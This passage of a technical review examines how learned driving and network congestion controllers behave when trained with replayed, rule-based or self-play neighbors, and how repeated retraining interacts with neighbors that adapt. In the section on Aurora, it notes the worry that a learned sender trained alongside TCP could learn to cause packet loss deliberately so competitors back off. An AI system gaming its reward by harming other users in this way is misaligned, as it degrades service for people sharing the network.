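| 0.5 seconds | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.10 |

The mixture did best, or within a few hundredths of a point of best, at every interval. But it never beat the better of the two pure settings by more than 0.1 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. The differences were larger at particular times within the six seconds. Training with simulated cars reduced collisions in the first second by over 23 percent compared with replay, while replay did better in the last two seconds. The study's explanation is that reactive cars teach negotiation, and that recorded cars keep behaving assertively when the simulated ones have drifted or become passive.

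That explanation assumes that the simulated cars reacted, but they probably didn't. Yadav and colleagues belong to the same research group and report identical collision figures for the replayed and simulated settings. They found that their simulated cars largely reproduced the recordings, which they attribute to the network's heavy reliance on where each real car later ended up. They had supplied that information to keep the traffic plausible. They conclude that both settings were effectively non-reactive.

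If the mixture's advantage isn't chance, it must then have another cause. Small errors in the simulated paths may have given the learner slightly more variety. The experiment also couldn't have revealed much benefit from negotiation, because none of the test traffic could negotiate.

### Checking whether the neighbors react

A simulator's label is therefore poor evidence of how its surrounding cars behave. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests their behavior directly. In each of its 2,636 scenes, a self-driving car follows a preset path that differs from the recording. The car may turn in another direction, change lanes, or just drive faster or slower. A planner proposed the paths, and the researchers filtered them by rules and then by hand, keeping those that put pressure on the surrounding cars but left them a reasonable way out.

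With replayed neighbors, the self-driving car had a collision in 83 percent of the scenes. The researchers chose scenes that would cause trouble for replay, so this isn't how often replay fails in ordinary training. The result confirms that a modest change of path can be enough to cause a collision.

They then let six learned traffic models control the neighbors and counted the neighbors that hit the self-driving car and were at fault. The average per scene was 0.98 in replay, about 0.14 with the four best models, and 0.62 with the worst. So the better learned models react, and in these scenes they avoid most of the collisions that replay produces.

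Learned traffic models react to a self-driving car much less well than the usual tests suggest. Those tests let the traffic model control every car, including the self-driving one, and reward it for resembling the recording. The model therefore has the self-driving car's next move available when it moves the other cars. Under these conditions, one leading model, SMART, averaged 0.0125 collisions per scene. When the self-driving car followed its own path, the average rose to 0.142, about 11 times as high. Resemblance to the recording also did not reliably predict how well a model reacted. MTR predicted recorded paths less accurately than CTG, but had less than a quarter as many collisions with a self-driving car that departed from the recording.

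Some collisions may have been avoided only because SMART's cars braked or accelerated harder than real cars can. They exceeded the limits for feasible acceleration in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for the recorded cars. A policy trained among them could learn to rely on neighbors that stop faster than real ones, as it could with uncapped IDM cars. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not train any driving policies in these simulators.

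### Why the studies disagree

The biggest reason the results disagree is probably how far each policy can stray from the recording. The policies in Waymax could take any path at any speed, and the choice of neighbors changed their results dramatically. DriveMLP's reward and the training targets of Yadav and colleagues both pull the car back toward a path that was safe among the recorded cars. Replay works for them because the car rarely does anything that would have made the recorded drivers act differently. Staying close to the recording suits imitating human drivers, but it is much less suited to discovering a way of driving that no human in the data used.

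The effect of replayed traffic also depends on the planning horizon, because a neighbor needs time to react and its reaction needs more time to affect the learner. DriveMLP weights a reward five seconds away at only 17 percent of an immediate one, and Canevaro and colleagues put its planning horizon at about 3.3 seconds. In the worst-case limit given earlier, the harm from a wrong neighbor grows with H(H + 1)/2, which is 6 for three one-second steps and 120 for the full 15 seconds of a nuPlan scene. Replay can therefore do more harm to a policy that looks further ahead to negotiate a merge.

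The replanning rate can affect results more than the choice between replayed and simulated neighbors. In the March 2026 study, the model trained with replay collided in 2.24 percent of runs when it planned every second and 3.08 percent when it planned every half second. That difference of 0.84 points is three times the largest difference between replayed and simulated neighbors at any one rate. DriveMLP made one decision per second in training and ten in testing. When Canevaro and colleagues trained it with two decisions per second instead, its score in IDM traffic fell from 86.51 to 82.28, more than it lost by moving from replay to IDM. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about neighbors only because they used different planning rates.

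Between planning updates, a simulated neighbor follows the plan it has already made, so like a recording, it doesn't react to other cars. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic models generally reacted better when they replanned more than once per second, although frequent replanning also lets small errors build up and doesn't help every model.

Neighbors described as "reactive" vary widely in how well they react. IDM cars brake dependably for whatever is in front of them, the cars used by Yadav and colleagues barely reacted, and the learned models in ReactSim-Bench fall in between. None of these experiments shows how much a policy would gain from training among neighbors that react as real drivers do, because no such simulated neighbors exist yet.

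### Testing one fixed rule with another

Most reactive tests in driving replace one static neighbor with another. IDM is a fixed rule, and the learned traffic models in ReactSim-Bench are also fixed, since their networks don't change during the test. Moving a policy from replay to IDM is a useful way to check how missing reactions affect it, and it resembles replacing the neighboring controllers. It doesn't test the policy against neighbors that learn from its behavior.

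A benchmark with IDM cars also doesn't cover retuning unless someone varies the IDM parameters. In the example of the 20-meter cut-in, reducing the desired time gap T from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds lowers the neighbor's braking from 4.4 to 1.7 meters per second squared. Many cars with adaptive cruise control have a button that similarly changes the following distance. A policy could score 86 among IDM cars with one setting and much lower with another, but the benchmark would report only the first score.

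To simulate adaptation, a simulator would need neighbors whose driving rules change over repeated encounters. For example, if one company's cars often cut in, other companies might update their cars to leave smaller gaps. A scene that lasts 8 or 15 seconds and restarts from the same recording each time can't reproduce this change. Self-play does change the neighbors during training, but a test with cars that don't adapt can't show whether this helped the controller handle neighbors that do.

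### From a replayed leader to 100 cars

One project has taken controllers trained partly on replay onto real roads, which are a harder test. The project, described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024), aimed to save fuel on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where dense traffic produces waves of braking and accelerating. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb a wave, so the cars behind it don't have to brake as hard.

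The controller was trained in a one-lane simulation, where it drove the second car in line. The lead car replayed a recorded highway drive, and 24 IDM cars followed the controller's car. The IDM parameters were chosen to make waves grow at low speeds, as they do in human traffic. The reward penalized fuel use by the controller's car and the cars behind it, along with harsh acceleration and gaps that were too small or too large.

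Replay is easier to defend here than at an intersection, because a car in a single lane responds to the car in front but has little effect on it. This is the one-way coupling from the two-loop example, where a recording can validly replace the neighbor. The cars behind the learner do respond to it, and they follow a reactive rule.

The exception is drivers in the next lane, who see a large gap and move into it. Lichtlé and colleagues left them out of training but added them to some of the tests, using a model fitted to data from the highway. The table shows how much the learned controllers increased the miles per gallon of 200 simulated cars when 4 percent of the cars used the controllers.

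| Recorded drive in front | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

On the fifth drive, where there was most to gain, this one missing reaction halved the saving. The controller still saved fuel on every drive, and on the first two it saved more with lane changes than without. These tests again used fixed rules for both the drivers who cut in and those who followed.

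In November 2022, controllers developed in this way ran on 100 cars on the highway. Such a trial can show whether a controller works among drivers who react, but it can't by itself show how much the static-neighbor assumption hurt performance. If the cars save less fuel than in the simulation, the cause could be the replayed leader, the IDM followers, the missing lane changes, the fuel model, late traffic data or the safety system that overrides the controller.

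Isolating the assumption's effect would require a second controller with the same network, reward and amount of training, but trained with neighbors that reacted. Both controllers would also have to drive in comparable traffic, which is difficult to arrange. If they ran on different days, their effects would be hard to separate from those of weather and demand. If they ran together on the same stretch of road, each group could change the traffic that the other met, because these controllers are designed to change traffic.

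## What happens when learned congestion controllers meet senders they were not trained with?

Network researchers can isolate the effect of a neighbor more easily than the highway team could. They run real sending software over an emulated link, replace one sender with another, and keep everything else the same.

### How senders share a link

The *round-trip time* is the time from sending a packet to getting the receiver's acknowledgment. The *bottleneck* is the slowest link on the path, and the *queueing delay* is the time packets spend waiting in its buffer.

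To keep the bottleneck busy, a sender needs one *bandwidth-delay product* of data in flight, which is the link's speed multiplied by the round-trip time without a queue. For a link of 100 megabits per second and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, that is 8 megabits, or about 670 packets. Any data beyond that waits in the queue. If the buffer holds one bandwidth-delay product, a full buffer adds 80 milliseconds of delay. A buffer four times as large can add 320 milliseconds, while one a fifth of the size adds at most 16 milliseconds but overflows after a small excess of data.

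Congestion controllers differ in what makes them slow down. Reno, an old version of the Internet's standard Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), raises its limit on packets in flight by one each round trip until a packet is lost, then halves it. Cubic, the default in Linux, raises its limit along a different curve but also slows down after a loss. Both are *loss-based*, so they fill whatever buffer the link has. *Delay-based* controllers such as Vegas slow down as soon as the round-trip time rises. This keeps queues short when every sender does it, but a delay-based sender sharing a link with Cubic slows down while Cubic keeps filling the buffer.

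BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the path's shortest round-trip time, and sends at the estimated rate. Its first version raises its rate by 25 percent every eight round trips to check whether more bandwidth is available. It doesn't use packet loss as a sign of congestion.

A learned controller that speeds up on a shared link therefore gets a different response from each kind of neighbor. Vegas slows down early, Cubic slows down after the buffer overflows, and the first version of BBR may hardly slow down. In the earlier formula, each neighbor gives a different q(b | s) on the same link.

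### Cross-traffic that never backs off

The easiest way to add competition to a test is to run a program that sends packets on a fixed schedule. In a hypothetical example, the program sends 6 megabits per second over a link that carries 10. A cautious controller that stops speeding up when the queue begins to grow gets about 4, and so does a more aggressive one that keeps speeding up until the first packets drop. Next to a Cubic sender, the cautious controller might get only 1 megabit per second and the aggressive one 9. The fixed schedule hides this difference because the program sends at the same rate whether the controller slows down or speeds up.

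Researchers met at Caltech in November 2007 to design standard tests for new versions of TCP. Their paper, *Towards a Common TCP Evaluation Suite* (Andrew, Marcondes and colleagues), calls generated packets that don't respond to other senders "not suitable" for most purposes. It recommends recording the size of each request, the size of each response and the pause before the next request, rather than when packets arrive. Simulated users then repeat these requests over real TCP connections, which slow down when the link is congested. The simulated users still make every recorded request however slow the connection is, whereas a real person might give up on a slow page.

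The same suite does use unresponsive traffic in one test, where the competing load on a 100-megabit link suddenly jumps from 0 to 75 megabits per second or drops back to 0. The test measures how fast a controller adjusts to a change in available capacity, which would be harder to measure if the competing traffic also reacted.

### One protocol for its own kind and one for TCP

The cleanest experiment on unfamiliar neighbors dates from 2014. Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, used a program called Remy that searches for congestion-control rules automatically. Remy simulates a candidate set of rules on a range of networks, scores it and refines it, which typically took up to five days on an 80-core machine. The score for each connection is

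log(throughput) − δ · log(delay),

where δ sets how much delay matters. Remy adds up the scores of all connections, so halving another sender's throughput pays only if it more than doubles one's own.

The researchers had Remy design two protocols for a link of about 10 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond round trip. Remy designed the "TCP-naive" protocol in simulations where the other sender always ran the same protocol. For the "TCP-aware" protocol, the other sender ran the same protocol half the time and behaved much like Reno the other half. The researchers then tested both protocols with each kind of neighbor in a different simulator.

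| Protocol | Next to a copy of itself | Next to a Reno-like sender |
|---|---|---|
| TCP-naive | Same throughput, 55% less queueing delay | Squeezed out, gets less than its fair share |
| TCP-aware | Same throughput, more than twice the queueing delay | Fair share, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than TCP-naive |

This small cross-test compares protocols that differ only in the neighbors they were trained with. Each protocol did better next to the neighbors it was designed for. Training for TCP neighbors gave the TCP-aware protocol longer queues whenever no TCP sender was present.

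The TCP-aware protocol behaved differently depending on whether TCP was present, rather than simply being more aggressive, although it had no signal identifying the other senders on the link. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this by switching a TCP sender on after exactly five seconds and off again after ten. The TCP-aware protocol kept a longer queue than the naive one while it was alone, but a shorter queue while TCP was present.

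The same study also measured the effect of other simplifications. On a path with two bottlenecks, a protocol designed for one bottleneck got 17 percent less throughput than a protocol designed for the real layout. The simplified layout otherwise did little harm, and the protocol designed for it still got 7.2 times as much throughput as Cubic. The TCP-naive protocol had a larger loss, getting about 26 percent less throughput than the TCP-aware one when TCP was present, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different simulated networks.

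Mistakes about link speed and round-trip time also did little harm, or the harm was easy to avoid. A protocol designed for speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second came within 3 percent of the throughput of one designed for 22 to 44, though with 46 percent more queueing delay. A protocol designed for a round trip of exactly 150 milliseconds failed badly below 50 milliseconds, but one designed for 145 to 155 milliseconds worked from 1 to 300.

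Changing the number of neighbors, however, hurt performance. A protocol designed for one or two senders caused huge queues or repeated packet loss when 100 senders shared the link, and one designed for up to 100 wasted capacity when there were only a few. A sender has to take spare capacity quickly if it is nearly alone, but slowly if a hundred others are about to do the same. The failure with 100 senders resembles the linear example, in which eleven weakly coupled neighbors destabilized a system that was stable with one.

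The study used deliberately simple simulations, and nobody can say how close Remy came to the best possible protocols. The TCP-aware protocol was also tested alongside the kind of TCP sender it had been designed for, so the experiment measures the benefit of knowing the neighbor in advance, not how the protocol would have done next to Cubic or BBR.

### Aurora, which trained alone

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) trained Aurora, the learned controller from the beginning of this reference, with no other senders sharing the link. The simulated links ranged from 1.2 to 6 megabits per second and varied in delay, buffer size and random packet loss, which went up to 5 percent.

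In tests with a single sender, Aurora used nearly the full capacity of links of up to 128 megabits per second, over 20 times the speed of any link in its training. It also learned to tell random packet loss from loss caused by congestion. On a link that lost 1 percent of packets at random, Aurora often sped up after a loss, while Cubic slowed down each time and left much of the link unused. Jay and colleagues explain that this is possible because congestion loss depends on the sender's rate and random loss doesn't.

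That distinction is safe only for a sender that is alone. If a neighbor causes the congestion, some of the loss will also be unrelated to Aurora's own rate, and ignoring it could be exactly the wrong response. (This is an inference from how Aurora trained, and Jay and colleagues didn't test it.)

"A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control," which introduced Aurora, warns that Aurora might treat other senders unfairly. It also warns that the obvious fix, training Aurora alongside TCP, might teach it to cause occasional packet loss so that TCP backs off and frees up capacity.

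Aurora's reward shows why this is plausible. It gives 10 points for each packet per second of throughput and subtracts 2,000 times the fraction of packets lost. Suppose Aurora sends a burst and loses 10 percent of its packets in one step, and the TCP sender then leaves an extra 25 packets per second free for the next ten steps. The loss subtracts 200 points, and using the free capacity adds 2,500. The reward doesn't count the neighbor's losses. Remy's score would have counted them, so there was less to gain from exploiting a reactive neighbor in its simulator. When the reward counts only the sender's own results, adding a reactive neighbor gives the policy something new to exploit, like the cars that always brake.

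Aurora was unfair even without such training. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, put one Aurora sender on a 100-megabit link with a growing number of Cubic senders. Aurora and BBR got 10 to 60 times the throughput of the average Cubic sender. People wrote BBR's rules by hand, so learned controllers aren't the only ones that can crowd out their neighbors. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, found unfairness among real services too, with one popular file-distribution service leaving competing applications as little as 16 percent of their fair share.

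When several Aurora senders shared an 80-megabit link, the one already occupying it also left almost no bandwidth for the others. Because Aurora was trained alone, even copies of itself were senders it had not encountered in training. Liao and colleagues attribute the result to the reward, which gives credit for throughput but not for sharing. The lack of neighbors in training explains it equally well, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

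### Three newer controllers next to Cubic

By 2025 developers had built several learned controllers to fix this problem. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, tested three of them at the University of Sussex, using the trained networks their developers had published. The tests ran for 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows (a flow is one sender's stream of packets). The three controllers had been trained with quite different neighbors.

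Orca combines Cubic with a neural network. Cubic adjusts the number of packets in flight after every acknowledgment, and the neural network overrides the result at longer intervals. Liao and colleagues say that earlier learned controllers, including Orca, were trained in environments designed for a single flow. Orca's developers expected it to share bandwidth fairly because Cubic does.

Sage learned from recordings of human-designed algorithms, including Cubic, Vegas and BBRv2. In some recordings, one sender runs alone under changing conditions. In others, the sender shares the link with Cubic, and the reward depends on how fairly it shares.

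Liao and colleagues trained their controller, Astraea, by self-play, with two to five copies of it sharing one link. Its reward includes a penalty for unequal throughput.

The Sussex team let each controller compete with one Cubic sender on a 100-megabit link. They varied the round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds and used three buffer sizes, given here as multiples of the bandwidth-delay product.

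| Controller | Buffer 0.2 | Buffer 1 | Buffer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Crowds out Cubic at every delay | Depends on which sender starts first | Usually gets less than Cubic |
| Sage | Often takes more than Cubic, with large variation | Yields most of the link | Yields most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even at most delays | Yields, almost completely above 140 ms | Yields almost completely above 60 ms |

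The same controller can take more or less than its fair share of bandwidth, depending on the buffer size. With a small buffer, Cubic loses packets often and slows down each time, while Orca does not. When several Cubic senders shared a small buffer with one Orca sender, the Orca sender got close to 100 times the average Cubic sender's throughput. With a large buffer, delay builds up well before any packets are lost, and controllers that try to limit delay slow down and lose bandwidth to the others.

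The starting order can matter as much as the buffer. At a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of 1, Orca dominated Cubic if it started first, but settled at a fair share if Cubic started first. With a buffer of 4, an Orca sender that started second got nothing. Mazilu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Orca relies on the shortest delay and the highest bandwidth it has observed. If Cubic has already filled the link, Orca never observes the link empty, so it treats the delay and bandwidth it gets alongside Cubic as properties of the link itself.

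Sage's results are disappointing because it was the only one of the three controllers with Cubic in its training data. Its developers had reported that it shares fairly with Cubic, and the Sussex team reproduced that result in the one setting the developers had tested, but not across the wider range of settings. Sage was trained on recordings of how other algorithms fared next to Cubic, whereas Remy's TCP-aware protocol was trained with a TCP sender that reacted to it. That might explain why Remy's protocol learned to compete successfully and Sage didn't, but the two methods differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

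Sage became more aggressive as more Cubic senders joined. The Sussex team suspects this is because Sage was never trained with more than two of them.

### Unfamiliar neighbors, delays and buffers

A learned controller may do badly in such a test because the neighbor, the link or both differ from those in its training. The Sussex data are detailed enough to separate these causes in some cases.

Astraea gives the clearest example of the effect of an unfamiliar neighbor. Its training covered links of 40 to 160 megabits per second, round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and buffers of 0.1 to 16 times the bandwidth-delay product. On a link well within those ranges (100 megabits per second, a 100-millisecond round trip and a buffer of 4 times the bandwidth-delay product), two Astraea senders share the bandwidth almost equally. When Cubic replaces one of them on the same link, Cubic takes nearly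 all the bandwidth.

Liao and colleagues examined Astraea's network to learn why it shares a link so well with copies of itself. An Astraea sender with a small share of the link tolerates more delay than one with a large share. Because both have the same queueing delay, the small one grows while the large one shrinks, until their shares are equal. This still worked in tests with many more copies than the five used in training. But it depends on every sender responding to delay in the same way. Cubic doesn't respond to delay at all, and in a large buffer it pushes the delay beyond what any Astraea sender tolerates.

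Training with copies may not have caused this weakness. Astraea's reward penalizes delay, which by itself favors yielding to a neighbor that builds queues. Vivace also penalizes rising delay and also lost to Cubic at every buffer size, even though it has no training phase and adjusts its rate by trial and error during each transfer. The 2014 experiment is better evidence that training neighbors matter, because it changed only the neighbors and kept the score the same. A corresponding test here would be to retrain Astraea with Cubic on the link and the same kind of reward.

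Learned controllers can fail at unfamiliar delays even when the neighbor is familiar. Astraea shared bandwidth less fairly with copies of itself at delays between 160 and 200 milliseconds, which were outside its training range. When four copies shared a link at 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept most of the bandwidth.

In another test, a single sender ran for 300 seconds with no neighbors while the researchers changed the link's bandwidth and round-trip time every ten seconds. Cubic and BBRv3 did best. Astraea got less than half of the available bandwidth, Orca also did badly, and Sage did worst. Orca and Astraea compare the current delay with the shortest delay so far, so when the path becomes longer, they treat the added delay as a sign of a queue and slow down. None of the three learned controllers had trained with round-trip times that changed during a run, and a better neighbor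 in the simulator would not have helped.

The learned controllers weren't worse in every test. When random packet loss varied instead of the round-trip time, Cubic did very poorly and all three learned controllers did slightly better than before.

The cause of some failures is unclear. Sage took more than its share from Cubic when the buffer was 0.2, a size outside its training range. Sage was also erratic next to its own copies with that buffer, so the buffer size probably explains much of the problem. Orca, by contrast, crowded out Cubic in a small buffer, even though two Orca senders shared a small buffer more fairly than a medium one. The combination of a small buffer and a Cubic competitor matters here, and testing Orca only with copies of itself would have missed the problem.

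The router's queueing method can also hide a sender's unfairness to other senders in a test. Liao and colleagues reported extremely fair and fast sharing among Astraea senders, while Mazilu and colleagues got good but weaker results. The published configuration files turned on *fair queueing*, in which the router gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn. The router then enforces much of the fairness, and a sender that transmits too fast mostly delays its own packets. Mazilu and colleagues believe this explains the difference, though they can't be certain.

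### The neighbors get replaced

All these tests used one or two kinds of neighbor, usually Cubic. On the Internet, website owners choose the controllers that send their pages and videos, and they sometimes switch. Researchers have surveyed these choices since 2001. A survey that year found that most of the sites it covered had already moved from Reno to its successor, NewReno, although most experts thought Reno was still the most common. By 2011, Cubic and two other algorithms together had overtaken NewReno.

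Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested the 20,000 most popular websites for *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*. Of the sites they could classify, 36 percent used Cubic and 22 percent used BBR, which had been released only three years earlier. They estimated that more than 40 percent of Internet traffic already used BBR because large video sites had adopted it, and they predicted that some version of BBR would replace Cubic as the most common congestion controller.

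That hasn't happened, at least by number of sites. Some of the same researchers repeated the survey in 2023 with a better tool. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) reported that BBR's share of all tested sites, measured from Ohio, had fallen from 18 to 15.5 percent, while Cubic had 41 percent. Some sites, including bbc.com, had gone back from BBR to Cubic. The list of popular sites had changed so much that only about half were in both surveys, so the small decline may matter less than the end of BBR's rapid growth. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (March 2026) still described Cubic as the dominant algorithm and the first version of BBR as widely deployed.

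The mix also depends on where the user is. About 14 percent of the sites used different algorithms in different regions. Amazon's site used BBR in every region the researchers measured except Mumbai, where it used Cubic. A controller trained alongside a typical American mix would have fewer BBR neighbors in São Paulo, where 6.4 percent of sites used BBR.

Counting sites understates the largest replacements, because a few companies send much of the traffic. Google's sites account for almost 14 percent of it. Google moved from the first version of BBR to the second, reportedly in 2020, and later to the third. The survey detected the third version on all of Google's sites and YouTube in June 2023, two months before its public release. Anyone who had trained a controller alongside the second version would have had no announcement that Google's senders now behaved differently.

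Two of the studies allow a rough comparison of how the old and new versions of BBR affect their neighbors. Both put one BBR sender on a 100-megabit link with a 30-millisecond round trip, a buffer of 1 and several Cubic senders. Liao and colleagues, who appear to have used the original version, found that BBR got at least 10 times the average Cubic sender's throughput. Mazilu and colleagues found that the third version got two to three times the average. The start times and other details differed, so the new version may not explain the whole gap, but the results suggest that changing the version can matter as much as changing the algorithm.

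Other owners don't publish their algorithms. In 2019 the census found that Akamai, a company that delivers web content for others, used its own algorithm on about 6 percent of the sites. Four years later, Akamai's sites still used an undocumented algorithm, but they now sent at a fixed rate for several seconds and then backed off, even when no packets had been lost. Mishra and colleagues couldn't tell whether Akamai had revised the algorithm or replaced it.

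Specialists disagree about which congestion controllers websites use. In *CCAnalyzer*, Ware, Philip and colleagues (2024) also surveyed popular websites in 2023 and found Google's new version of BBR. But they concluded that Akamai had largely switched to the first version of BBR and that Cloudflare, another large host, used it too, whereas Mishra and colleagues had found many of Cloudflare's sites moving from BBR to Cubic. The two surveys used different lists of sites and different methods, and either could be right about a particular site on a particular day. Anyone building a simulator with the Internet's real mix of neighbors in 2023 would have had to choose between them.

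## What happens when neighbors adapt to the learned controller and it is retrained in turn?

Google would presumably have revised BBR regardless of which learned controllers shared its links. But a neighbor can also change in response to the learned controller. In the earlier example, companies make their cars leave smaller gaps because a rival's cars often cut in. The rival then retrains its cars on traffic that those cars have changed.

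### Two reasons for a neighbor to change

If a neighbor changes for reasons unrelated to the learned controller, its sequence of rules q₁, q₂, q₃, … would be the same under any policy the controller followed. The developers can record the neighbor's new behavior and retrain the controller, and the new policy fits until the next change.

If the neighbor adapts to the policy π, its behavior is better written q_π. Retraining then finds a best response to neighbors that will change again once the new policy is on the road. Researchers call predictions and policies *performative* when deploying them changes the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of traffic predictions, where drivers jam the route that the system recommends.

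A log of drifting behavior doesn't show whether neighbors are responding to the policy or changing for some other reason. One check is to stop retraining the policy for a while. Neighbors that only respond to the policy should eventually settle, so any continued change must have another cause.

### A retraining loop in numbers

Suppose a controller chooses a number x, the neighbors' behavior is a number z, and the controller's loss is (x − z)² + x². After each deployment the neighbors move to z = 1 + e x, where e is the strength of their response. In *repeated retraining*, the developers measure z, find the best x as if z were fixed, deploy it, and measure again. For a fixed z the best choice is x = z/2, so

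x_next = (1 + e x)/2.

With e = 0.5 and x starting at 0, repeated retraining moves x to 0.5, then 0.625, then 0.656, and x settles at 2/3. The neighbors are then at z = 4/3, and the best response to that is x = 2/3, so further retraining changes nothing. The loss at this point is 0.889.

But at x = 0.4, the neighbors would be at 1.2 and the loss would be only 0.80. Retraining with z fixed at 1.2 gives x = 0.6 and a predicted loss of 0.72, but the neighbors then move to 1.3 and the actual loss is 0.85. The next retraining gives a slightly lower predicted loss of 0.845, but the actual loss rises to 0.878 when the neighbors move again.

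With e = −2.4, the neighbors move strongly in the opposite direction. Retraining gives 0, 0.5, −0.1, 0.62, −0.244, and each swing is 20 percent larger than the last. Every retraining fits the latest data exactly, so the training results show no sign of a problem.

The developers can estimate the strength of the response from the sequence of retrained values, and Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough. The first retraining changes x by 0.5 and the second by −0.6. The ratio of the second change to the first is −1.2, and doubling it gives e = −2.4. The developers could then calculate the resting point of the loop, 0.227, and set x to that value directly.

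This works only if the neighbors have no other reason to change. Suppose their owner also raises the constant from 1 to 1.2 between the two retrainings. The second retraining then gives x = 0 instead of −0.1, and the same calculation gives e = −2. Hardt notes that when conditions vary over time, such ratios isolate the response only with further assumptions.

### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended this idea to policies that act over many steps. In its framework, deploying a policy π changes both the transition function and the rewards. V(π, π′) is the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. Ordinary training maximizes V(π, π′) over π, where π′ is the policy that was running when the data were collected.

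A policy π_S is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it produces:

V(π_S, π_S) ≥ V(π, π_S) for every π.

A policy π_O is *performatively optimal* if no other policy does better once the environment has responded to each:

V(π_O, π_O) ≥ V(π, π) for every π.

In the worked example with e = 0.5, the stable choice is 2/3 and the optimal one is 0.4.

Mandal and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one state and two actions. If the policy takes action A with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for A and 1/2 + εθ for B. Always taking B is stable and gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Taking A a quarter of the time gives an average of 1/2 + ε/8. A could represent letting another car in and B going first, with other drivers more accommodating toward a car that sometimes yields. Retraining would remove the yielding, because B has the higher reward in data from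 any policy that sometimes takes A, and other drivers would then become less accommodating.

Most of the theory nevertheless concerns stable policies, since developers already retrain repeatedly. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all earlier methods in this field are designed to find a stable policy, which is generally suboptimal, and tries to find the optimal one instead.

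### When retraining settles down

In the worked example, each retraining multiplies the distance from the resting point by e/2, so retraining converges only if e is between −2 and 2. With e = 3, x grows without bound rather than oscillating, starting with 0, 0.5, 1.25, 2.375.

The example is a special case of Hardt's formula

f_next = (α f\* + β f)/(1 + δ),

where f is the current prediction, α f\* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on it, β is the strength of the response, and δ is the weight of a penalty on large predictions. Retraining converges from any starting point exactly when |β| < 1 + δ. The strength of the response can differ between situations, so retraining could settle for highway driving and diverge for merges.

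A larger penalty therefore makes retraining more stable. With e = −2.4, doubling the weight of the x² term in training makes x converge to 0.185. But the original loss is 0.171 there, compared with 0.103 at the unstable resting point, x = 0.227. Hardt argues that the penalty does less damage when only the ranking of options matters, since in his basic model it scales all predictions equally. This argument applies better to a recommender system than to a controller, which has to choose an actual steering angle or sending rate.

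For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy* d, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting less. They assume that a change in d changes the rewards by at most ε_r times as much, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times as much. A stable policy then always exists, but retraining may not reach it. They prove that it does if training also subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² and

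λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. In words, the weaker the response, the fewer the states and the shorter the planning horizon, the smaller the penalty that guarantees convergence.

The guarantee requires a very large penalty. With ten states, γ = 0.9, constant rewards and ε_p = 0.001, λ has to exceed about 190,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy, and it favors spreading time evenly over all states and actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may well converge with a far smaller penalty.

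*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) derives a similar condition for systems like the two-loop example, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action. If disturbances die out, a stable solution exists when the sum of the system's sensitivities to the policy over the whole run is small enough. If disturbances grow, the condition also requires the sensitivities to be smaller early in the run, because the effect of an early reaction has more time to grow.

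Both papers mention self-driving cars that change how other cars behave. But Mandal and colleagues ran their experiments in a small grid world with one responding agent, and Cai and colleagues simulated stock investments. Neither group measured how strongly real drivers respond. In the worked example, whether retraining converges depends on the strength of that response.

Real neighbors take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models gradual change by making each new environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the policy stays the same, the environment gradually settles. The paper compares retraining after every round with *delayed* retraining, which keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining.

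In the worked example with e = −1, suppose the neighbors move only 10 percent of the way to their new position in each round. Retraining every round then reduces x's distance from the resting point to at most 1 percent of its initial value after 29 retrainings. Waiting for the neighbors to settle each time requires only seven retrainings, but each wait lasts about 44 rounds. Rank and colleagues also propose a mixed method that waits and then trains on data from several rounds, not just the last. In their simulations, it converged significantly faster than the other two methods.

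### Several controllers that learn at once

A neighbor may respond because it is also a learning controller. Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues tested this case in a simulated network of 11 routers and 18 links (*Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, 2022). One computer requested data from another at a constant rate. Four routers had learning agents, each of which chose between two next hops using only its own measurements. The rewards penalized long round trips and retransmissions.

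The researchers trained the agents for 50 one-minute episodes at each of five request rates. A fixed rule that uses the path with the shortest delay until that path fails beat the agents' throughput by 10 to 36 percent.

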